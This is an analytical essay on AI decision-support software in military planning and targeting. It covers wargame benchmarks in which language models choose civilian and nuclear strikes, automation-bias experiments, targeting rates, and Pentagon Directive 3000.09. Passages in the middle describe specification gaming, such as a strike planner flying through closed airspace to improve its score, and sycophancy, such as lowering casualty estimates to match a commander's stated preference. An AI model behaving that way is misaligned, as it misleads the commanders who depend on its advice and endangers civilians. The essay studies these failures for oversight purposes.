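A viable plan can still be unlawful. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested how often language models choose strikes on civilians. The October 2025 benchmark covers OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. All three companies have since replaced these models with newer ones.

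Each simulation is an air conflict among six invented countries, with the same model playing all six for 14 turns. On each turn, a country can take up to three actions from a list of 30, which includes diplomatic messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes hit military targets, such as an airbase, and five hit dual-use targets, such as a port, that serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five hit targets that Drinkall classes as purely civilian: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

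Two of the four measures count strikes per simulation, one for civilian targets and one for dual-use targets. A strike on a civilian target appears to break the principle of distinction, which forbids attackers to target civilians, while a strike on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on the circumstances. The other two measures estimate harm as the mean and maximum expected civilian deaths across the targets a model strikes. Drinkall used three historical attacks to give each type of target an expected number of civilian deaths, such as 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. A model that struck one bridge and one hospital would have a mean of 107.5 and a maximum of 210.

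| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries taking up to three actions per turn for 14 turns can take at most 252 actions per simulation. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4 percent of that maximum, yet two-thirds of its simulations contained at least one. Even a low rate per recommendation becomes serious when a system makes hundreds of recommendations. Only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in civilian strikes per simulation, and no models differed significantly in dual-use strikes.

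The strikes also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. The mean expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and all three models showed an upward trend. A test limited to one plan at the start of a crisis would not detect this increase.

Drinkall does not present these rates as forecasts. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to choose them, and the estimates of harm are rough. The study also had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better in the same game. The results do show that models differ, so an armed force's choice of model partly determines how often its software will propose unlawful strikes.

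### Nuclear crises and the objection from role-play

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put newer models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Their makers have since replaced these models too.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional operations to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers or ranks. A random accident sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that suffered it knew.

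| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are shares of the 14 times each model played a side, so 7 percent is a single case. That case was the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice higher. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

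GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply when games had a fixed final turn. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of games. Each scenario had its own deadline, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, but still concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent.

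*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an older wargame study, gave human experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. The models tested are now long out of date.

Some commentators took Payne's study as proof that AI will create dangerous new routes to escalation once it is part of military decision systems. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* rejects that reading, arguing that language models in war games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind real conflicts.

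The objection also applies to planning software. Payne's models played national leaders who had to choose one action and could win or lose. The briefings gave the two leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable, so the models may have made some of their bold choices because the role called for them. A staff tool instead lists options for someone else. A model that would pick a nuclear strike when playing a president might rank it last, or leave it out, when advising one.

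However, the difference in roles does not show that the advice would be safe, so somebody has to test the advice directly. A tester could give a model the same crises, ask for a ranked list of options, and count how often the list includes withdrawal or a concession. If these options were always missing, the commander would be choosing from a biased list. The tester could also add a deadline to half of the cases, since real plans nearly always have one, and see whether the lists become more aggressive.

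### Where the failures come from

CSET groups the ways in which decision-support systems fail under three headings: scope, data, and the interaction between people and machines.

Scope covers what the system is for and whether its users know this. AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. A planning system trained on summer river crossings may recommend boats during a spring flood. A chat-style tool makes such failures harder to notice, because it will answer questions about floods, air strikes and hospital evacuations in the same confident tone, regardless of which topics its developers tested.

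Data in war is usually scarce, wrong and skewed. If most of the brigade's drones watch the southern bank, the northern bank will look empty, and the software will favour crossing there. The enemy can exploit this by hiding units where it expects few sensors.

The third heading covers how the output affects the person reading it. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. DefenseScoop reported that in the second DASH experiment, tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which increased the battle managers' confidence. Such reasons help only if they actually produced the ranking. Otherwise they add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

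AI researchers also classify failures by their technical cause. One cause is specification gaming, in which a system achieves the goal as written but defeats its purpose. Suppose a developer scores river crossings by the number of vehicles on the far bank after six hours. The top plan might send 200 supply trucks over first, because they are light and quick to ferry, and leave the tanks behind. In a real example from a simulator, an air-strike planner flew through closed airspace because its score carried no penalty for doing so. Testers who judge the plans with the same score will record this failure as a success, so they need a second measure that the software was not built to maximise.

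Poor generalisation, which CSET lists under scope, means that a system fails in unfamiliar settings. The failure is not visible in the list of options, because the system scores three plans for an unfamiliar battle to one decimal place, just as it did in training. To find the problem, a tester can change one fact at a time, such as the river's depth or the enemy's tendency to stay put, and check whether the ranking changes in the right direction. If the system still recommends boats when the current doubles, it is probably relying on a pattern rather than on the facts of the crossing.

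Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If a commander types "I'm leaning towards the bridge", the model may rank the bridge plan first and lower its casualty estimate. The commander would take this as independent support, although it only reflects the stated preference. The sycophantic answer would even score well on a test that measures agreement with the commander's intent.

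A simple check is to enter the same problem twice, once with a remark favouring the bridge and once with a remark favouring the boats. Neither remark changes the river or the enemy, so the estimates for each plan should stay the same. But if the commander gives real guidance, such as that a slower crossing is acceptable to save lives, the ranking should change, because the guidance changes what counts as a good plan.

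## Human judgment when the options come from a machine

A commander who gets a ranked list of options from software still has to decide what to do with it. US policy requires weapon systems to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon wrote this standard for weapons rather than planning software, but it shows what American officials mean when they promise that a person will stay in charge.

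### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase goes back to the first version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued that November. The directive applies the phrase to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the 2023 rewrite kept it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the phrase largely through an August 2018 US government paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. That paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The *Primer* adds that human judgment requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually.

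The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the main issue as making sure that machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. This can include letting a weapon select and engage specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it, which the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists as one use of autonomy. Since the commander can't judge those targets in advance, their judgment would presumably concern the weapon, the area and the time.

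The standard is flexible for a good reason. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and it could be sunk if an officer had to study each incoming missile. But the flexibility also makes it hard to say in advance what would violate the standard, because the wording sets no minimum time for a decision and does not settle which facts a person must see first. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the rewritten directive for missing a chance to clear up such ambiguity.

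The standard also applies to designers. A system can be "designed to allow" judgment even if its user approves everything without reading it. The Department of Defense's 2023 announcement lists a separate requirement that people who authorise or operate these weapons do so with "appropriate care", but this requirement doesn't specify how much care is appropriate.

### What an approval can mean

Suppose the commander of the river brigade approves the plan to rush the road bridge at two in the morning. That approval could mean any of these things:

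- Formal approval: someone with the authority to say yes has said it. This tells an investigator whom to ask, but the commander may not have read past the title.
- Informed approval: the commander also understands the plan, including what it assumes and how it could fail. The commander knows, for instance, that it depends on the enemy leaving the bridge intact, and that the boats came second.
- Independent judgment: the commander also compares the plan with something the software did not supply, such as the opinion of an engineer who has seen the bridge, and would refuse the plan if the two disagreed badly enough.

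The signature on an order looks the same whether or not the commander judged the plan carefully, and the number of plans a commander refuses is also weak evidence of careful judgment. Suppose software recommends 1,000 plans and 100 of them have a serious flaw. A commander who refuses 5 percent at random stops 5 flawed plans and 45 sound ones, and 10 percent of the approved plans are still flawed. A commander who also refuses 45 sound plans but catches 60 flawed ones cuts that share to about 4.5 percent. An inspector therefore needs to know which plans a commander refused and how many of those were flawed.

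### The case that approval is not a check

The worry about machine-made options can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A check needs grounds for refusal that do not come from the system under review.
2. The software selects the facts, the options and the scores that the commander sees.
3. The commander has too little time to look for anything else.

If all of this is true, the commander's approval is at best informed, and the information comes from the software. But each premise has exceptions.

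Commanders need sources outside the software more for checking its facts and forecasts than for deciding what is worth doing. They can sometimes catch a factual error using only what is on the screen, for example if the plan sends 60-tonne tanks over a bridge that the software's own map rates at 40 tonnes. If the software forecasts 40 deaths and the commander thinks the far bank is not worth 40 lives, the commander can refuse the plan without a second source. But if the true figure is 200, the commander has judged the plan on a wrong forecast.

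Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, which is an objection to the second premise. A commander in 1990 saw three of the many plans a staff might have drawn up, and the staff chose which reports to mention. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes conventional planning as the work of a group of people with different expertise, with checks and balances built in. AI may consider the same factors, he says, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its decision.

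Replacing several specialists with one model could make flaws in a plan more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose five specialists review a plan independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing a certain flaw. The probability that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If one model does the work of all five and has the same 30 percent chance, it misses the flaw 70 percent of the time. To match the group, the model would need an 83 percent chance of noticing the flaw, much higher than any single specialist's.

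Real staffs are less independent than this. Officers read the same intelligence summary and work for the same boss, and in Vietnam whole chains of them passed on body counts they had reason to doubt. A good model might also notice far more than 30 percent of flaws. Still, the argument applies to any system promoted mainly as a way to reduce staff. When 20 people with Maven match the targeting output of 2,000, there are 1,980 fewer people who might object, even if many of them were never in a position to do so. Splitting the work among several AI agents may not restore independence, since agents that run on the same model may miss the same flaws.

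Software can widen a commander's view. A tired staff may stop at three plans, and if software generates ten, one of them may be a plan that nobody had considered. This is an advantage if the plans differ in their key assumptions. Ten plans for crossing a river at different points don't protect the commander against a hidden battalion if they all depend on the northern bank being empty. It would be more useful to ask the software for the best plan if the bank is empty and another for if it is occupied.

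*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested, on civilian tasks, what happens when people see a model's options before giving their own answer. On 122 questions where confidence was low, the model had 46 right and 76 wrong. "Top-2 assistance", which showed people the model's output directly, made them much more accurate on the questions the model had right. It brought no meaningful gain on the others, where people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. For a brigade, this suggests having officers answer questions such as "can the bridge carry tanks?" before anyone opens the model's ranked list of courses of action.

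### Experiments on automation bias

Whether commanders would defer to planning software depends partly on psychology. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the error of rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

Deferring to a machine and overriding it can both cause deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and established practice had favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

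*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a national-security setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten real rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. In most of the real rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random and came with a note that its source was either extensively tested or still in testing.

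People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the comparison holds, a one-day introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to defer to it.

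The curve is an imperfect measure of bias because it includes switches to correct answers. The drop at its upper end is also based on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an AI background scale from 0 to 1.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by looking at the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right, where this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets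 and 18.2 percent for the public.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the source was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The public's rates were nearly the same in the two cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Like the cadets, a commander may make good use of a plain statement of how a planning tool was tested.

Kahn and colleagues credit training as a likely cause of the gap in automation bias between West Point cadets and the comparison group, but their study can't show this because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the comparison group. They also took the survey three years later, when AI tools were far more common. Still, the gap remained after adjustment for practice scores and AI background.

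Kahn and colleagues' other main result is less convincing. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which makes aversion look far more common than bias. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

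Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study.

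This seriously undermines the assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a computer proposes, but it doesn't show that their approval works as a check. Suppose officers approve 90 percent of bad strikes proposed by a human and 80 percent of those proposed by a machine. They trust the machine less but still approve most of its bad strikes. The extra detail is a real improvement if it lets an officer test a recommendation against other sources. If it comes from the same system and the officer can't verify it, it may only make the officer more comfortable with the recommendation.

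In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues gave participants simulated choices of whether to shoot, with or without software that labels objects on a screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). In simple situations, where participants felt sure of what they saw, the labels made no significant difference. This fits the first premise of the argument well, since people who had their own grounds for a decision had little need for the software's.

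Courses of action rarely offer such grounds. In all of these military experiments, participants judged an object or a strike, and none chose among battle plans. The aircraft task also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. These may be the more important kind of error when software generates the options, because a commander can examine three plans carefully and never think of a fourth that the software dropped.

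People may check a tool's plans less well as the tool becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a tool errs in 10 percent of its plans and its users catch half of the errors, so 5 percent of all plans go ahead with a mistake. A later version errs in only 2 percent, but its users have relaxed and catch a tenth of the errors. The brigade is now safer, because only 1.8 percent of plans go ahead with a mistake, but the human check is much weaker.

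### How much time there is

The third premise, that time is short, is the easiest to quantify. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), announced that American forces had struck more than 5,500 targets in Iran in Operation Epic Fury. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said AI tools could shorten processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

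The operation began on 28 February, so the figure of 5,500 targets covers 12 days and averages about 460 a day. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists about 6,000 by the following day, the same rate. By 28 March the command's total was more than 11,000, and the average had dropped to about 380 a day.

At 460 a day, there is one target every 3.1 minutes around the clock. How long a person could spend on each depends on how many people share the work, which CENTCOM has not made public. The staffing in this table is hypothetical:

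| Reviewers on duty at any time | Minutes per target, one reviewer each | Minutes per target, three reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 31 | 10 |
| 40 | 125 | 42 |

Forty reviewers would have two hours for each target, which is enough for a careful look. A single commander approving every target would have three minutes for each, even without sleeping. Parallel review makes time for careful review by moving the decision down to more junior people, while the senior commander approves a summary. This can be sensible, but the judgment on each target is then the junior reviewers' rather than the commander's.

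The calculation could be far off in either direction. Planners may have prepared and reviewed many of these targets months or years before the war, since missile factories and headquarters do not move. Reviewers in March may then have had to check only whether anything had changed. One decision can also cover several targets on the same base. On the other hand, the count includes only targets that US forces struck. If reviewers turned down half of the proposals, they had 920 a day to review. Careful review of every target at this rate would have taken a large staff or a lot of earlier work, but the figures do not show whether CENTCOM had either.

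The rate of approvals can be a problem even if each approval is sound. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Somebody who approves these one by one checks that each target is lawful, but nobody has to consider whether destroying all 18,000 is wise. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and it is unclear whether armies at war would show more restraint without the software.

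### The reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known claim that approval has become a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely a person in Gaza is to be a militant. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation of it in April 2024, based on Israeli military sources. Responsible Statecraft, summarizing the investigation, reports that scores ran from 1 to 100 and blames the high civilian toll on the technology combined with lax rules of engagement. A reader comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that puts the number of targets at more than 37,000 in the early weeks of the war. The passage also cites reports that many operators approved a target in as little as 20 seconds.

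One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about 17 twelve-hour shifts. If the reports are accurate, human review hardly limited the pace.

Israel disputes this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) records that its military rejects "outright" the claim that the tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. A later press account in the NZ Herald describes a longer procedure for sites such as tunnels and rockets, in which an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds those that pass to a target bank. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

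The problem remains under that last explanation, because the human judgment moves from the individual case to the cut-off score. Suppose that at a certain cut-off 10 percent of the people on the list are not militants. If the list has 10,000 names, a commander who accepts that cut-off puts about 1,000 people on it by mistake with a single decision. Only the later reviewers could then find them, so it matters a great deal how long those reviewers took, which the public evidence doesn't settle.

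### Giving a commander grounds to refuse

Much of the argument about human judgment concerns the person at the end of the process. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that the legal debate has focused on how long operators have to decide and what they know. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that looking to that person for safety is a mistake, because a late override under time pressure is the least reliable way to correct a faulty system.

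Planning often allows more time than targeting. The river brigade has 36 hours, and software that drafts plans in minutes frees some of the staff's twelve hours for checking. CSET sees a similar opportunity in planning daily air sorties, which now runs on a 72-hour timeline, and thinks AI could shorten it without loss of human judgment. But a headquarters can use the hours it saves for checks or for a faster tempo. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that there is less room for deliberation once speed and scale become the measure of success.

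Before a brigade crosses a river, for example, two officers who have not seen the software's list of options could draw up their own plan from the raw patrol reports, and the commander could compare that plan with the list. If they agree, the commander has some independent support, and if they don't, the commander has a specific disagreement to look into. This would take perhaps a few hours, which a brigade can spare for one crossing.

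A headquarters could not re-examine all 460 targets approved each day, but it could re-examine a random sample. Suppose a separate team checks 5 percent of approved targets, or 23 a day, and recognises every error in its sample. If 2 percent of approved targets are mistakes, the team has a 37 percent chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 96 percent chance within a week. The checks would come too late for most of the people at the wrong addresses, but the commander would learn within days that the approvals were not catching the errors.

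## Where the rules draw the line between a weapon and advice

The US armed forces have to test a homing missile and review its legality before they field it. They may have to do the same for software that recommends where to aim the missile, depending largely on whether the rules count that software as a weapon. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version.

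### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once activated. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select single targets or a specific group, but not a general type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Missiles that home in on four tanks an officer has picked out behind a river bend are semi-autonomous, while a drone that circles over the far bank and attacks whatever tanks it finds is autonomous.

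Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Among other things, the officials verify that commanders can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that the weapon stops or requests instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets requires a new review.

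Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer

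The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. But the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, which apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again when the software changes. Operators must be trained and have an interface they can readily understand.

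Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is in practice. According to a 2019 congressional research report quoted by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular system. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiment, ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the 2023 version of the directive came out. He told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements.

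### Why advice mostly falls outside

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems" and leaves the definition of that term to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. A program that drafts three ways to cross a river does not engage targets, so it cannot be an autonomous weapon by itself.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon comes closer to covering software that advises commanders. It includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to operators and prioritise the selected ones, provided that an operator decides what to attack. Targeting software does much the same, but the definition covers these functions only when a weapon system performs them. The testing duties therefore apply to software inside an air-defence battery that ranks incoming aircraft. The directive does not clearly cover a separate program at headquarters that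 ranks 50 buildings so that an officer can email the top ten to a bomber squadron, although that program's errors could kill more people than the battery software's.

The review of an autonomous weapon can still extend to planning software. Before the weapon enters development, the senior officials must verify that commanders will be able to exercise judgment in the planning processes envisaged for it. If those processes rely on software that generates courses of action, the officials have good reason to examine the software too. This applies only when the software is used with a weapon that needs the review.

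### Four outputs from the same software

Suppose the river brigade's software produces four things in one evening. The directive treats them very differently.

| Output | Does the directive apply? | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Resupply schedule | No | Little or none |
| Scheme of manoeuvre | No | Whether the software needs legal review as a "method of warfare" |
| Ranked target list with weapons assigned | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | Where the weapon system ends |
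| Complete plan sent to armed drones after one approval | Yes, at least to the drones | Whether the commander or the software selected the targets |

The resupply schedule sets when trucks bring fuel. It doesn't select targets or apply force. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI should still apply, since they cover its AI capabilities in general. They call for auditable methods and for testing within well-defined uses, but are much less detailed than the directive. A bad schedule can also kill people, for example if tanks run out of fuel under fire on the far bank. The directive's line depends on who or what applies force, so dangerous advice can fall outside it.

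A scheme of manoeuvre sets out which units move where. Even if it names no targets, it can determine where most of the violence will happen, because an attack through a town brings the fighting into the town. The commander's duties under the law of war therefore apply to the scheme. Besides distinction, these include proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precautions to spare civilians.

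*AI Decision Support Systems*, a May 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of a ranked target list. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and gives each target a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The software then warns that the available bomb has a larger blast radius.

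A person makes the choices in this example, so even if the software were part of a weapon system, that system would be semi-autonomous. It would need testing and legal review but not senior approval. Whether the software is part of a weapon system may depend on what it is connected to. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes experimental programmes that connect decision support to fire control, so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically. The same list could go to the squadron by email or to a launcher over a data link, but the data link makes it much harder to argue that the software is separate from the weapon.

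The drone system is autonomous if the plan tells the drones to destroy any artillery they find in the northern sector, or if the software picks new targets after the approval. In either case, the system selects targets itself and needs the senior review unless an exemption or waiver applies.

If the plan lists 40 specific vehicles and the drones attack only those, the Pentagon could argue that the commander selected all 40 by approving the plan. But the directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, and the software identified the vehicles. Yet it also lets a semi-autonomous weapon point out potential targets to its operator, which suggests that accepting a machine's suggestion can count as selecting a target. On that reading, a commander who approved the plan after two minutes would have selected 40 targets at an average of three seconds each.

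### What carries over from autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compare autonomous weapons with decision support for targeting. They find that much of the long debate about autonomous weapons also applies to decision support. AI in either kind of system can fail in ways that users find hard to predict or even notice. The same rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to both, and legal responsibility stays with people. The widely held view that people must be able to foresee and control a weapon's effects can serve as a starting point for decision support. So can the usual accountability measures, such as audit trails and a clear chain of command.

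Safeguards designed for autonomous weapons work less well for software that advises commanders. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks unless something stops it, so designers limit its targets, area and running time, and may give the operator a switch to turn it off. Advice does harm only when somebody acts on it. If a brigade's planning software has a serious flaw, switching it off after the commander has issued an order based on its advice does not undo the order's effects. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its advice.

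Autonomous weapons and decision support also raise different legal concerns. A commander judges whether an attack is lawful before activating an autonomous weapon, and the situation may then change. With decision support, the commander makes that judgment after reading the output and may rely on it too much. Decision support is also used in more stages of targeting, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage, so errors can enter earlier and be harder to trace.

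A single machine can fall into both categories. A Patriot missile battery leaves the decision to engage a target to its operator in manual mode but engages targets by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision-support system can become an autonomous weapon in practice if its users passively approve its recommendations. They suggest policymakers look at how a system is connected and who has to authorise what, since a fixed label may not describe how it works in use.

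### Legal review and the "method of warfare" question

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare. Reviewers must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon can be lawful in general but unlawful in certain settings, and the reviewers should identify those settings.

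The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policies. Directive 3000.09 calls for a legal review when the Pentagon intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. Weapons that go through the senior review need a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding.

Article 36 extends to means and methods of warfare, whereas the directive requires legal review only for weapon systems. The same planning software might therefore need a review in a country that is party to the protocol, but not under the directive in the United States.

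Roughly, a means of warfare is equipment for fighting and a method is a way of fighting. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued that decision support is a means if it is integrated into a weapon platform and a method if it influences how weapons are used. States have not yet addressed the question systematically. On the ICRC's view, software that produces a ranked target list would need a legal review. Software that produces a scheme of manoeuvre probably would too, because the scheme shapes where and how units use their weapons. Software that schedules resupply probably would not need one.

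The ICRC's test is hard to limit, however. The Army's staff handbook, with its planning ratio of three attackers to one defender, also influences how weapons are used, and it would be odd to review the handbook as a method of warfare. One possible distinction is that staff can read the whole handbook and apply it themselves, whereas the software applies its rules to a particular battle and displays the result.

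Lawyers could not read every plan such software might produce, but they could review how it behaves. They could run it through many scenarios and count how often it proposes strikes on hospitals, much as Drinkall's benchmark did with language models. They could also check how it scores plans. CONCORD, an experimental air-strike planner, had no term for civilian harm in its score, and a reviewer would want to know that before any commander used a similar planner. Like other testers, they would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever the model changed.

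### Should the directive cover decision support?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the rules for weapons should also cover software that advises commanders, because it shapes the decision before a person enters the process, and people under time pressure find its recommendations hard to verify. They want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. They also call for careful review by operators of every AI-generated target at each stage, logs and readable records of the software's reasoning, and a legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare.

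Reviewing every target at every stage may be possible even in a large war. Suppose a headquarters handles 460 targets a day, the average rate of American strikes in the early days of the Iran war. If each target is reviewed at three stages and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take 230 hours a day and need about 20 officers on twelve-hour shifts. Readable records of the software's reasoning help only if they accurately reflect that reasoning, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest making this a condition of purchase.

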